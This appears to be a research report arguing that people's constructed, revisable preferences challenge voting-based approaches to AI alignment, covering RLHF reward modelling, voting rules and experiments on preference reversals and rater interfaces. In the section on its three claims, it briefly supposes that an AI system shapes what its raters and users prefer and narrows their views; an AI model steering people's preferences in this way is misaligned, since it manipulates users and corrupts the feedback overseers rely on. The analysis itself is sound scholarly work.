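# Constructed and revisable preferences as an objection to voting models of AI alignment

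## What voting models of AI alignment assume about people's preferences

AI alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to act in line with what people intend, want or value. People disagree about these things, so the developers of a widely used system have to decide, openly or not, how to combine conflicting judgments. Some researchers propose doing this with social choice theory, the mathematical study of how a group can turn its members' differing preferences into one decision. This report calls these proposals "voting models of alignment" because voting rules are the theory's best-known subject.

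A voting rule takes people's preferences as its input. The objection is that people often work out what they prefer while they are answering, change their minds when they think further, and may come to want different things through using the AI systems that learn from them. How much this matters depends on where preferences enter the procedure. The natural place to look is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) describes as the primary strategy of the leading AI companies.

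### How RLHF turns judgments into a trained model

RLHF starts from a language model already trained on a large body of text. Developers collect two responses to a prompt and ask a person, called a rater, which is better. In some versions, raters rank several responses, and developers often split each ranking into pairs.

The developers then fit a reward model, a second model that takes in a prompt and a response and returns a single number. The usual link between these numbers and the raters' choices is the Bradley-Terry formula, which Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, set out as follows. If r(y) and r(z) are the scores of responses y and z, then

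P(a rater prefers y to z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(y) − r(z)))).

Two options with equal scores each have a 50 per cent probability of being chosen. An option that scores 1 higher than the other has a probability of about 73 per cent, and one that scores 2 higher has about 88 per cent. Developers choose the scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. They do this by minimising the sum of a penalty, log(1 + exp(−(r(winner) − r(loser)))), over all comparisons. The penalty is close to zero when the winner's score is far above the loser's, and it grows as the loser's score rises above the winner's.

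In the last step, the developers train the language model to produce responses with high scores, while penalising it for departing too far from the original model. In the ideal case, the new probability of a response is proportional to its old probability times exp(βr), where r is the response's score and β sets how strongly training favours high scores. When β is large, small differences in score lead to large differences in behaviour.

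Taken literally, the Bradley-Terry formula describes one scale of quality that all raters perceive with some noise. Conitzer and colleagues note that RLHF methods assume a ground-truth reward function of this kind. That assumption fits reasonably well when raters are checking whether a summary is accurate, but poorly when they hold different views on how a chatbot should talk about religion. Each response still gets a single score, so the score has to be a compromise between the raters' views, and the fitting procedure determines which compromise. RLHF can therefore be read as voting, with the raters' comparisons as ballots and the penalty function as the rule for counting them.

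### Profiles, rules and a worked example

A preference profile lists everyone's preferences over the options. An aggregation rule turns a profile into one collective choice or ranking. In *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare* (1950), the economist Kenneth Arrow defined a "social welfare function" as a rule that gives a full collective ranking for each set of individual rankings.

Suppose 100 raters rank three responses, A, B and C. Forty rank A over B over C, 35 rank C over B over A, and 25 rank B over C over A. Four common voting rules treat these rankings as follows.

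| Rule | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality (first places) | 40 | 25 | 35 | A |
| Pairwise majority (contests won) | 0 | 2 | 1 | B |
| Borda count (2 points for first place, 1 for second, 0 for third) | 80 | 125 | 95 | B |
| Instant runoff (votes in the final round) | 40 | out | 60 | C |

Plurality picks A, although 60 of the 100 raters put A last. In pairwise contests, B beats A by 60 to 40 and C by 65 to 35. The Borda count also picks B. Instant runoff eliminates B, which has the fewest first places, and C wins because the 25 raters who liked B best then count towards it. The same rankings can therefore make any of the three responses win, depending on the rule. The rules can also disagree on other sets of rankings. Conitzer and colleagues give a profile of 23 voters on which the Borda count, instant runoff and a third method, ranked pairs, each put a different option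 first.

The Bradley-Terry fit also belongs in the table because, with unlimited comparisons and a free score for every response, its scores rank responses exactly as the Borda count does. Halpern and colleagues prove this, and *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) includes it as a theorem. A response's Borda points equal the votes it collects over all its pairwise contests (B's 125 points are 60 against A plus 65 against C). At the minimum of the penalty, the votes that the formula predicts for each response must add up to the votes it actually received. A higher score always means more predicted votes, so ranking by score gives the same order as ranking by Borda points.

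If every pair in the profile above is compared equally often, the fitted scores are about 0.34 for B, −0.07 for C and −0.27 for A, and only the gaps between them matter. The scores reproduce B's total of 125 but not the individual contests. They imply that 65 per cent of raters prefer B to A and 60 per cent prefer B to C, but the actual figures are 60 and 65 per cent respectively. If the original language model produces B and C equally often, training with β = 1 makes B about one and a half times as likely as C, and training with β = 10 makes it about 60 times as likely.

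Real reward models depart from this ideal, since developers have few comparisons and one set of parameters for all responses. Halpern and colleagues report that a fitted reward model with a simple linear form can rank one response above another even when every rater prefers the other. Developers also change the voting rule, perhaps without thinking of it as one, when they reduce several raters' answers to a majority label before fitting. This amounts to using the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by the number of majority contests they win.

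### The fixed-input assumption

All of these calculations took the 40, 35 and 25 as given. The fixed-input assumption is that each person's preferences exist before the procedure starts and that the procedure does not alter them. Arrow stated both parts explicitly.

Voting models assume, first, that people's preferences already exist. In his 1950 article, Arrow set out to get from "a set of known individual tastes" to a social decision. He assumed that each member of the community has a definite ordering of all conceivable states of society. His chooser compares every possible pair of options before learning which options are available, and these comparisons are consistent.

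The second half of the assumption is that the procedure doesn't change people's preferences. Arrow stated it in *Social Choice and Individual Values* (1951), the longer study from which the article comes. He treats what each person values as given data, "not capable of being altered by the nature of the decision process itself". This wording comes from the online collection Quotewise, which attributes it to Arrow but doesn't name the book. He presented the assumption as the standard view in economics and classical liberalism, and added that Thorstein Veblen, J. M. Clark and Frank Knight had called it unrealistic.

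He kept it because of what it makes possible. If the method of choice can itself affect what people value, he argued, it becomes much harder to know what it means to call one method better than another. The example shows why. The complaint against plurality was that it picks a response which 60 raters put last, while the Borda count picks one that nobody puts last. That complaint compares two rules on the same profile. Suppose instead that asking raters for a full ranking leads them to think differently about the responses than asking for a single favourite does. Then there are two profiles, one for each rule, and each rule might do well by its own. (This is a different matter from tactical voting, where people know what they want and misreport it. Arrow set that aside as a separate simplification.)

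Political theorists have met the same difficulty. In *Rational Choice, Deliberative Democracy, And Preference Transformation*, Landwehr contrasts rational choice theory, which treats preferences as stable and as coming from outside the decision process, with the theory of deliberative democracy, which holds that discussion can transform them. Landwehr is sympathetic to the second view but sees a problem with its extreme form. Preferences are also a measure of how well off people are, so if deliberation changes them entirely, no outside standard remains for judging its results.

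Voting models allow people's preferences to change, but they assume, as Arrow did, that the act of choosing does not itself change them. Arrow wrote in 1950 that the social ranking will in general vary as individuals' values vary, and a voting rule can handle that by counting their new preferences. The argument that people's tastes drift over a decade is therefore a weak objection to his model, although it may be a strong objection to an AI system whose developers collected ratings once and kept using them.

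RLHF makes the same assumption in statistical form. Halpern and colleagues treat raters' answers as samples from a preference relation that exists in the population, and at times they give each rater a hidden personal reward function. Much of the research they survey tries to recover these hidden quantities from limited data. For instance, a single comparison per rater cannot distinguish a population that is indifferent between two responses from one that is evenly split between strong opposing views. Under some structural conditions, two comparisons per rater are enough to identify how the types of rater are distributed, but this requires both answers to come from the same underlying preference. Asking more questions helps to measure a preference that already exists, but if the questions help to produce the preference, asking more of them may simply add to that effect.

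### What Conitzer and colleagues propose

The fullest statement of the voting approach is the 2024 position paper by Conitzer and colleagues. The paper argues that RLHF already aggregates preferences, in an opaque or flawed way, and that developers should do so deliberately. It breaks the task into questions that social choice theory has studied: what the options are, who gives feedback, in what form, and how to combine it.

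The options are less obvious for a language model than in an election. Arrow's framework, as described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem*, begins from given alternatives, such as the candidates who stand. A language model has no such list, so the options might be a handful of sampled responses, all possible responses, or probability distributions over responses. To decide who should be asked, Conitzer and colleagues start from everyone the system will affect and suggest borrowing from the methods used to select representative citizens' assemblies.

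They give three tests for deciding which feedback to collect. It should be natural for people to give, informative about their preferences and values, and usable for training. Free comments in a text box pass the first two tests but, with the methods of 2024, fail the third. Sorting responses alphabetically is natural and usable but reveals nothing about the rater's preferences. They suggest letting raters choose among formats, including approval votes, pairwise comparisons, partial rankings, imprecise ratings ("between 7 and 9") and verbal comments that a language model converts into a ranking. They also say that the choice of input may affect both how the system is aligned and the people who give the feedback.

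To combine the input, they propose "reinforcement learning from collective human feedback". In one version, a jury of raters ranks the same responses, an explicit aggregation rule combines the rankings into one, and the developers fit the reward model to the result. In another, the developers train a model to predict how a rater with given characteristics would score any response, apply it to a representative sample of the population's characteristics, and aggregate the predicted scores. A more radical variant holds a simulated vote of this kind each time a user sends a prompt. The predictive versions depend most on the first half of the fixed-input assumption, because most of the votes they count are on responses that the people in question have never seen. A predicted vote can be right or wrong only if there is a fact about what those people would prefer.

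Conitzer and colleagues then ask which of voting theory's standards carry over. One is independence of clones, which requires that adding a near-copy of an option not change which other option wins. Suppose 52 per cent of a group prefer a Chinese restaurant to an Indian one. If the Chinese restaurant's two floors are listed as separate options, its vote can split, and the Indian restaurant can win a plurality with 48 per cent. The Borda count also violates this requirement badly. This matters for chatbots, whose responses are often near-copies of each other. Another standard is resistance to strategic answers. A rater who thinks a response deserves a 3, and expects two others to give it a 6, can pull the average from 5 down to 4 by reporting a 0, but the median stays at 6 whatever that rater reports. Both standards protect people's real preferences from distortion by the procedure.

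Conitzer and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no real preferences behind people's answers. They write that elicitation, or getting people to state or show their preferences, "often makes idealized assumptions", such as that each person has well-defined and consistent preferences and reports them with some random noise. They cite research on kidney allocation in which people became indecisive when their answers would have moral implications. To correct for such effects, developers would need a model of the "true" values behind the answers. Conitzer and colleagues ask whether those values correspond to anything real, whether correction would throw away information, and whether somebody could abuse it to remove inconvenient feedback. They leave these questions open.

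### The objection as three claims

The objection that preferences are not fixed contains three claims, though critics tend to present them as one. The claims need different evidence, and each could be true or false independently of the others.

One claim is that people's preferences are constructed, meaning that people form them when asked, from whatever considerations are salient at that moment. This seems to happen in the preference reversals that psychologists study, where people's ranking of two options flips with the form of the question. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* mentions two ways this could affect AI training: the visual display of choices influences what people prefer, and raters' preferences may shift as they label many examples in a row, while the reward model treats the examples as independent. If the claim is true, the rankings used in the vote depend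 partly on how the question was designed, and changing the design can change the winner even when the options and the voters stay the same.

Another claim is that people revise their preferences on reflection. Landwehr describes someone who wants a long life, and so wants vitamins and prefers fresh vegetables, but then learns from a reliable source that frozen ones contain more. The person now prefers frozen vegetables but still wants a long life. The original preference may have been firm, not made up on the spot. If the claim is true, one person can sincerely cast different ballots before and after reflection, and the voting rule alone can't justify counting the first instead of the second.

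The remaining claim is that the AI system itself changes what people prefer. Developers may keep gathering feedback during training, so some of the people who judge a system have already used it. Halpern and colleagues raise a related worry that systems tailored to individual users could narrow what those users read and reinforce their existing views. The claim contradicts the second half of Arrow's assumption, and it could hold even for people whose preferences were firm and well considered before they used the system. If it is true, the outcome of one vote influences how people vote in the next, and a high approval rating may show only that the system has led people to approve of it.

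## How people form preferences while answering a question

Most of the evidence that people construct preferences while answering comes from experiments with simple bets. An experimenter can ask about the same bet in several ways, and the answers should match if the person already has a preference. They often differ, in a direction the experimenter can predict.

### Preference reversals

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, asked 173 students about pairs of bets with nearly equal expected value (the average payout over many plays). In one pair, the safer bet gave a 99 per cent chance of winning $4 and a 1 per cent chance of losing $1, an expected value of $3.95. The long shot gave a 33 per cent chance of winning $16 and a 67 per cent chance of losing $2, an expected value of $3.94. The students chose the bet in each pair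 that they would rather play. About an hour later they saw each bet on its own, imagined that they owned a ticket to play it, and named the lowest price at which they would sell.

The students chose the safer bet over the long shot 51 per cent of the time but put the higher price on the long shot 88 per cent of the time. This pattern is called a preference reversal. If the students had been voting, the safer bet would have narrowly won a vote by choice, and the long shot would have easily won a vote by price.

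In one further experiment, students named the most they would pay for a bet. In another, 14 students played the bets on a roulette wheel for real money, after long instructions and three rounds of each question.

| Experiment | Priced the long shot higher after choosing the safer bet | Priced the safer bet higher after choosing the long shot |
|---|---|---|
| Selling prices, imaginary bets | 83% | 6% |
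| Buying prices, imaginary bets | 51% | 27% |
| Selling prices, real money | 56% | 11% |

The effect is weaker when people name buying prices, because they ask for more as sellers than they offer as buyers. The students' selling prices for long shots averaged $3.56 above expected value, while their buying prices averaged 4 cents below it.

Indifference doesn't explain the reversals. On a four-point scale of how strongly they preferred the chosen bet, students who had picked the safer bet averaged 3.10 when they later reversed and 3.06 when they did not. Random slips don't explain the reversals either. Lichtenstein and Slovic supposed that each person has one true preference and sometimes reports the opposite by mistake, with one error rate for choosing and another for pricing. If p is the probability that a person truly prefers the safer bet, p(1 − p) can be calculated from how often each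 combination of answers occurs. That product cannot exceed 0.25, but the three experiments gave values between 0.27 and 0.32. At p = 0.5, which brings the product closest to those values, slips should produce equal numbers of reversals in each direction. In the first experiment, the reversal that Lichtenstein and Slovic had predicted made up 42.5 per cent of all answers, and the opposite reversal made up 3.1 per cent.

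The economists David Grether and Charles Plott suspected that the psychologists' methods had produced the effect, and in *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979) they tried to eliminate it. They paid one group according to how the bets turned out and another a flat fee, and they let people say they were indifferent. They also asked some people for a cash equivalent instead of a selling price, in case the word "selling" led people to bargain. The reversals persisted. When people on a flat fee chose the safer bet, they put a higher price on the long shot 56 per cent of the time, compared with 70 per cent for people playing for money. But people playing for money chose the safer bet less often (36 per cent of the time against 49), so the predicted reversal made up roughly a quarter of all answers in both groups.

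The effect isn't confined to students. In *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, Lichtenstein and Slovic repeated the experiment with casino patrons and found reversals for bets with both positive and negative expected value.

### Why the form of the answer matters

Lichtenstein and Slovic attribute the reversal to the different methods people use to price a bet and to choose between bets. A person pricing the long shot starts from the $16 prize, because it is already in dollars, and then lowers the figure for the poor odds and possible loss. Odds are hard to convert into dollars, so people adjust crudely. Some subtract a fixed amount, and others multiply the prize by the chance of winning and ignore the loss. The price usually ends up too high. The safer bet needs hardly any adjustment, since a 99 per cent chance of winning $4 is worth almost $4. A person choosing between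 the bets has no such starting figure and can compare the odds and losses directly.

The buying-price experiment supports this account. Across its 49 pairs, the size of the possible losses affected what people chose but not what they bid. People chose the safer bet 73 per cent of the time when the long shot had the larger loss, and 34 per cent of the time when it had the smaller loss. The relative size of the prizes affected bids but had almost no relation to choices.

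Psychologists have generalised this into two mechanisms. The first is scale compatibility, in which an attribute counts for more when the answer is in the same units. A cash prize, for example, counts for more when people are asked to name a price. Tversky, Sattath and Slovic (1988) proposed the second, the prominence effect, in *Contingent Weighting in Judgment and Choice*. The most important attribute counts for more when people choose between options than when they adjust one option to match another. One of their problems compared two road safety programmes. The first would hold yearly deaths to 500 at a cost of $55 million, and the second would hold them to 570 for $12 million. About two thirds of the people who chose between them took the first. Other people were asked what the first programme would have to cost to be exactly as good as the second, and only about 4 per cent gave figures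 that implied they preferred it at $55 million.

Fischer and Hawkins (1993), in *Strategy Compatibility, Scale Compatibility, and the Prominence Effect*, found the same split more widely. People were more likely to favour the option that was better on the most important attribute when they chose or said how strongly they preferred one option than when they matched options or gave cash equivalents. Ratings fell in between. For bets, scale compatibility seems to explain most preference reversals. In a 1990 study, Tversky, Slovic and Daniel Kahneman traced about two thirds of reversals to the overpricing of long shots alone.

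### Judging options together and one at a time

People's answers can also reverse when the scale stays the same. In *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, Hsee (1996) asked 116 students what they would pay for a second-hand music dictionary. Some saw two dictionaries side by side and others saw only one. The website Read the Sequences reports these average prices.

| | 10,000 entries, like new | 20,000 entries, torn cover |
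|---|---|---|
| Seen alone | $24 | $20 |
| Seen together | $19 | $27 |

The gap between the prices of dictionaries seen alone was only marginally significant (p = 0.1), but the reversal as a whole was highly significant. Hsee's explanation is that few students know whether 10,000 entries is a lot, while anyone can tell that a torn cover is a defect. People who see only one dictionary therefore judge it by the condition of its cover, while people who see both can tell that one has twice as many entries.

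Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues (1999) describe a test of this explanation in *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options*. Students priced one or both of two CD players. The first had better sound, and the second held 20 discs instead of 5. The description gave sound quality as a distortion figure that most people cannot interpret. Students who saw both players offered more for the better sound ($228 against $204), while those who saw only one offered more for the larger capacity ($256 against $212). The reversal disappeared among other students who learned the best and worst distortion figures on the market. They offered more for the better sound whether they saw both players ($222 against $186) or only one ($222 against $177).

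This effect is harder to classify than the reversal with bets, because seeing two options together tells people something about what is good or bad on each attribute, whereas a frame, strictly speaking, adds no relevant information. Sunstein (2018), in *On Preferring A to B, While Also Preferring B to A*, argues that the experiments leave open whether either way of judging is reliable, so they don't show that people should always see options side by side. Hsee and colleagues describe a study by Lowenthal that found a similar reversal in voting. People who compared two candidates voted for one who would bring 5,000 jobs but had a misdemeanour conviction over one who would bring 1,000 and had a clean record. People who judged the candidates separately rated the one with the clean record higher, so a ballot and an approval rating would have chosen different winners.

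### Answers from people who have no settled view

People in these experiments at least understood what was at stake, but survey researchers have worried more about people who have never thought about the question. The political scientist Philip Converse studied a survey in which the same Americans answered the same questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. He reported in 1964 that on a typical policy question only about 13 people in 20 took the same side in two successive interviews, when tossing a coin would have given 10. The 1956 answers predicted the 1960 answers about as well as the 1958 answers did. If people had been gradually changing their minds, the longer gap should have shown more change. On one question, about leaving electric power and housing to private business, the answers fitted a population in which a minority held firm views and everyone else answered as if at random. Converse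 later called these seemingly random answers non-attitudes.

Some people will even give opinions about things that don't exist. In a 1980 study, George Bishop and colleagues asked Americans about a fictitious "Public Affairs Act", and about a third gave an opinion when the question didn't offer "no opinion" as an answer. Converse's conclusion is less secure. Christopher Achen argued in 1975 that vague questions caused much of the instability in people's answers, and he found far more stable attitudes after correcting for measurement error.

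John Zaller's *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992) offers a less bleak account. Zaller argues that most people hold a mixture of considerations on any political issue, some favouring one side and some the other. When an interviewer asks a question, they average whichever considerations come to mind at that moment instead of recalling an existing opinion. Their answers can therefore change between interviews even if their beliefs don't, and the wording or the preceding question can shift the answers predictably. In one of the best-known cases, from the early Cold War, just over a third of Americans would let communist reporters work in the United States when that question came first. Nearly three quarters would when interviewers first asked them whether American reporters should be allowed to work in Russia. The earlier question seems to have brought fairness to mind.

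The choice blindness experiment of Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues (2005) also raises doubt about how well people know their own choices. They showed 120 people pairs of photographs of faces and asked which face was more attractive. The experimenter then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for the reasons, but in 3 of the 15 trials used sleight of hand to substitute the other face. Participants noticed the switch at the time in only about 13 per cent of these trials, and in no more than 26 per cent counting later suspicions. Many explained a choice they had not made, sometimes citing features that only the substituted face had. Researchers have since looked for the same effect among people who rate AI outputs.

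The experiment is better evidence about how people explain their choices than about what they prefer. A person may have liked the first face a little more and then forgotten which it was. Still, the same laboratory reported in 2014 that people who saw the pairs again tended to pick the face they wrongly believed they had chosen. A false report about one's choice can apparently become a preference.

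### Which findings held up

Preference reversal is one of the more reliably replicated findings in this literature. Collins and James (2015) note that it persisted under Grether and Plott's changes to the method, and other laboratories have reproduced it many times. Framing and context effects have replicated less consistently.

In the standard framing experiment, published by Tversky and Kahneman in 1981, respondents imagine a disease that threatens 600 people and choose between a sure outcome and a gamble. 72 per cent chose the sure outcome when it was described as 200 people being saved, but 22 per cent chose it when it was described as 400 people dying, which is the same outcome. The Many Labs project repeated the experiment across 36 samples in 2014 and found a clear effect, about half the original size. Economists have built formal models of choice that treat such frames as an extra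 input.

The attraction effect has been harder to replicate. When shoppers choose between a cheap product and a better one, adding a third that is plainly worse than the better one, but not plainly worse than the cheap one, is supposed to make more of them choose the better one. Simonson and Tversky explained this and related results by proposing that people judge trade-offs by comparison with the other options in the set. In 2014, Shane Frederick, Leonard Lee and Ernest Baskin reported that the effect appears when products are described by a few numbers but mostly fails when people see pictures of the products or try them. That year, Sybil Yang and Michael Lynn also reported that they found a reliable effect in only 11 of 91 attempts. The researchers who first described the effect replied that many of these tests did not meet the conditions it requires. They may be right, but that would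 also mean the effect occurs only under narrow conditions.

The effects of arbitrary anchors also shrank in later work. Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec (2003) had students write down the last two digits of their social security number before bidding on goods such as wine and chocolate. Students whose numbers were above the median bid 57 to 107 per cent more than the others. Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Zacharias Maniadis (2012) tried several designs and found only weak effects of this kind. Many Labs found strong anchoring, but on factual estimates, such as the distance between two cities.

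The results on separate evaluation have mostly replicated. Hsee (1998) found that people who saw only one option valued 7 ounces of ice cream in an overfilled cup above 8 ounces in an underfilled one. *Interpreting studies where the main finding replicates but not the control condition* (2025), a conference abstract, reports that a replication with 403 people found this "less is better" pattern in all three studies it repeated, though in one the effect fell from 0.74 to 0.32 standard deviations. The replication found weaker support for the unsurprising half of the reversal, that people who see both options prefer the one that offers more. FORRT's *Distinction Bias*, an atlas entry, lists a mixed replication of the related claim that seeing options together makes people overestimate how differently the options will make them feel.

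### Made from nothing, assembled or discovered

Researchers interpret this evidence in different ways, and the differences matter for anyone who plans to count preferences as votes. On the most radical interpretation, people have no preference before the question and make up an answer on the spot. Converse's random answerers fit this well. So did Ariely and colleagues' anchoring results, because the bids were consistent with each other (students offered more for the better wine) even though their general level depended on a meaningless number, but weak replications have since removed some of that support. The experiments with bets also fit the radical interpretation poorly, because Lichtenstein and Slovic needed pairs with nearly equal expected value to get reversals, and people's choices responded sensibly to larger losses.

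Slovic's *The Construction of Preference* (1995) and the work of John Payne, James Bettman and Eric Johnson on the "adaptive decision maker" support a more moderate view. People have some fairly stable values. They want more money and fewer deaths, and they dislike losing. But they often lack a fixed rate for trading these against each other, so they work one out when they need it. Payne, Bettman and Johnson add that people have several methods for this, from weighing every attribute to looking only at the most important one, and choose between them based on how much effort each takes and how accurate it is for the task.

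Mellers, Ordonez and Birnbaum (1992) found some support for this view. Under certain conditions, one set of subjective values for odds and prizes could account for both ratings and prices, provided that people added the two values when rating a bet and multiplied them when pricing it. In a hypothetical case, the safer bet scores 9 for its odds and 3 for its prize, and the long shot scores 4 and 7. Adding puts the safer bet ahead by 12 to 11, but multiplying puts the long shot ahead by 28 to 27, so the preference reverses even though the underlying values stay the same. The CD player experiment also supports this view, since students wanted good sound throughout and only needed to learn what the distortion figure meant.

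Plott (1996) proposed a more optimistic account, the discovered preference hypothesis, in which people have consistent preferences but don't fully know them at first. Their early answers are impulsive, but with practice, incentives and feedback, their choices come to reflect what they want. If this is right, preference reversals result from inexperience, and a developer could in principle collect better votes by giving people practice first.

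The 14 students who played for real money in 1971 still produced reversals, even though they answered three times and were reminded of their first two answers before the last. Lichtenstein and Slovic then interviewed 11 of them. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion. Three changed theirs only after the experimenter explained how someone could use their answers to take points from them. The experimenter could sell them the long shot at their own high price, let them swap it for the safer bet, buy that back at their own lower price, and start again. The last two refused to change anything and insisted that their answers reflected their true feelings.

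Market experience can make people's preferences more consistent. Cox and Grether (1996), in *The preference reversal phenomenon*, compared market and non-market settings and varied incentives, repetition and feedback. In their repeated auctions, the lopsided pattern of reversals had largely disappeared by the fifth round. John List's studies of sports card traders also fit this, because experienced dealers showed less of the usual reluctance to give up something they already owned.

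These results don't show that the traders discovered a preference they had all along. Bidders in repeated auctions see the market price after each round, and Graham Loomes, Chris Starmer and Robert Sugden (2003) found that people's bids move towards it. If so, the market partly shapes the valuations it appears to reveal. Jacinto Braga, Steven Humphrey and Starmer (2009) found that market experience gradually removed the usual reversal and then produced the opposite one, with people choosing the long shot and pricing the safer bet higher. Plott's hypothesis does not predict that. The hypothesis would be easier to defend if different kinds of practice led the same person to the same ranking, but there is little evidence that they do.

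Each reading probably fits some questions better than others. Discovery is most plausible for goods that people buy repeatedly and live with, because they can notice when they have chosen badly. The moderate view fits most of the laboratory results, including those on new products and trade-offs between money and lives, where people know what matters to them but have not settled how much of one thing they would give up for another. The radical reading fits technical policies people have never heard of. A rater who compares two chatbot responses about religion may care a great deal about the subject, but sees no later consequences that would reveal a mistaken choice. Practice could still make that rater more consistent, but the developers could not tell from this consistency whether the rater had found a preference or settled into a habit.

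## How the way of asking changes the feedback used to train AI

Designing a feedback interface is like designing a questionnaire. Designers decide whether raters choose between two responses, score them one at a time or rank several. They also decide whether raters can call a tie, how to order the responses on the screen, and what to tell raters to look for. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) lists many of these decisions and finds that existing RLHF projects make them very differently, often without fully explaining them. The experiments with bets suggest that such details could change which response wins, and researchers have now tested several of them on the kinds of judgments that developers collect.

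### Choosing, scoring and ranking

To compare two formats fairly, researchers need the same people to judge the same items both ways. Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, did this with 15 experts on Chinese painting. Five experts in each of three genres judged 50 paintings on five qualities, such as composition and brush technique. They scored every painting from 1 to 5 and also compared paintings in pairs, choosing one or calling a tie.

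The experts agreed more when they compared paintings than when they scored them. Kendall's W, which runs from 0 for unrelated rankings to 1 for identical ones, averaged 0.795 for the comparisons and 0.697 for the scores. The gap tended to be wider for more subjective qualities, such as artistic conception. Zhao and colleagues attribute the gap to experts using the scale in different ways. But W depends only on rankings, so an expert who is simply harsher than the others doesn't lower it. The coarseness of the scale may matter more. With 50 paintings and five possible scores, each expert must give at least ten paintings the same score, which leaves those ten unranked against each other.

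Comparisons lose information too, because they show which painting is better but not whether either is good. Zhao and colleagues used two statistical methods to turn the comparisons into scores from 1 to 5. The results differed by 0.157 points on average when some of the experts' scores fixed the scale, and by 0.282 points when nothing fixed it.

Higher agreement also doesn't mean a format measures the right thing. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) tested AI models as judges and added a distracting feature, such as a more assertive tone, to some responses. The distraction reversed 35 per cent of the judges' pairwise choices but changed only 9 per cent of their scores. Some of that difference arises because a small shift in opinion can reverse a close choice without changing a score. But a developer who trains on the choices still gets the reversed labels.

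Human raters also give different answers in different formats. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) collected explanations along with scores and rankings. In one case where the scores and rankings disagreed, people who ranked the responses complained that the losing one was "a bit unnatural" compared with the winner, while people who scored them mostly explained why each was good. This resembles Hsee's dictionary experiment, in which the torn cover mattered most to people who saw only one dictionary.

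Ties are a further problem because the Bradley-Terry formula doesn't allow for them. A rater who sees no difference has to pick a side, and may pick whichever response is easier to click. Zhao and colleagues used an extension of the formula by the statistician Roger Davidson. In its standard form, for responses with scores a and b, the chances that the first wins, the second wins, or they tie are in the proportions exp(a) : exp(b) : ν·exp((a + b)/2). The number ν sets how common ties are. If ν is 1 and the scores are equal, a third of answers should be ties. Using a single ν for everyone assumes that all raters are equally ready to call a tie, which seems unlikely.

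### Order, wording and instructions

An experimenter can easily demonstrate the effect of order by swapping two responses and asking again. *Direct Advantage Regression* (2025) reports that AI models acting as raters more often picked the response shown second. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) swapped the order of two business models and found some change in the answers of all three AI models it tested.

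A small bias of this kind can decide a close vote. Suppose 10 per cent of raters always pick the second response, and 52 per cent of the others prefer response A. If A always comes first, it gets about 47 per cent of the votes and loses. If each order appears equally often, A gets about 52 per cent and wins. Randomising the order therefore removes most of the harm, though margins are still slightly narrower than they would be without the bias.

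Screen layout and question order also affect people's answers. *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023) describes an earlier experiment in which people labelled tweets. When both questions were on one screen, they marked 41.3 per cent of the tweets as hate speech and 40.0 per cent as offensive. When the questions were in a different order, the figures were 39.3 and 33.8 per cent. The paper also cites survey research showing that people respond differently to "forbid" and "allow" in a question about cigarette advertising, and that wording affects answers about opinions more than answers about facts. If this carries over to AI training, judgments about how a chatbot should discuss religion will depend more on wording than judgments about whether a summary is accurate will.

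Instructions can change what raters are judging. Long Ouyang and colleagues described in 2022 how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI told raters to put helpfulness first when labelling training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. Under the first instruction, a rater could prefer a response that helps a user do something risky, and under the second the same rater could reject it without having changed their mind.

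### Changing the raters to fit the formula

When people's answers don't match a formula's predictions, researchers usually change the formula. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, first released in 2025, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues instead tried to bring people's answers closer to the predictions.

Participants watched pairs of short clips from a simple driving game and said which they preferred. The vehicle lost a point for every move, gained one for each coin and 50 for reaching its goal. People can judge such clips by the total points scored in each, which the researchers call "partial return", or by how far the driving fell short of the best possible play, which they call "regret". A vehicle that picks up two coins while wandering away from the goal may score more points than one heading straight for it, even though it has driven worse. A training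 algorithm has to assume that raters use one method or the other.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues taught everyone the scoring rules and then tried several ways of steering their answers.

| What the researchers changed | People per group | Answers moved towards points? | Answers moved towards good driving? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showed the relevant figure beside each clip | 39 to 43 | Yes | Yes |
| Taught people to calculate the figure | 10 | Yes | Yes |
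| Taught the calculation in one game and tested it in another | 10 | Yes | No |
| Reworded the question | 9 | Yes, slightly | Too little to rule out chance |

The control group for the last row answered "Which path do you prefer?", and the other groups answered "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" In a version of the game with random events, the rewordings had no significant effect in the intended direction, and one significantly moved answers towards a method it was not meant to encourage. The wording therefore affected answers in ways the researchers could not fully predict.

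The steered answers usually led to a better reward function for the game, although people trained to add up points produced worse training data than the control group. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues argue that they changed how people express a preference, not the preference itself. That is plausible in a game with a published scoring table. But there is no such table for a chatbot's answer about religion, and a question about "immediate outcomes" might give raters the standard they then apply. The paper also cites experiments by Treiman and colleagues, in which people who believed they were training a learning system sometimes overrode their own judgment to teach it a norm.

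### The same rater on similar questions

These experiments don't measure how often raters contradict themselves in existing datasets. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for such contradictions in two datasets in their conference paper *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*. The first is PRISM, which Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues released in 2024. It contains people's conversations with many chatbots and their scores for the replies, on a scale up to 100. The second is PluriHarms, for which Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people to score the harmfulness of 150 prompts from 0 to 100. The raters saw an example for each end of the scale (a question about the weather in Seattle at 0, a request for help with child trafficking at 100) and used their own values to judge what fell in between.

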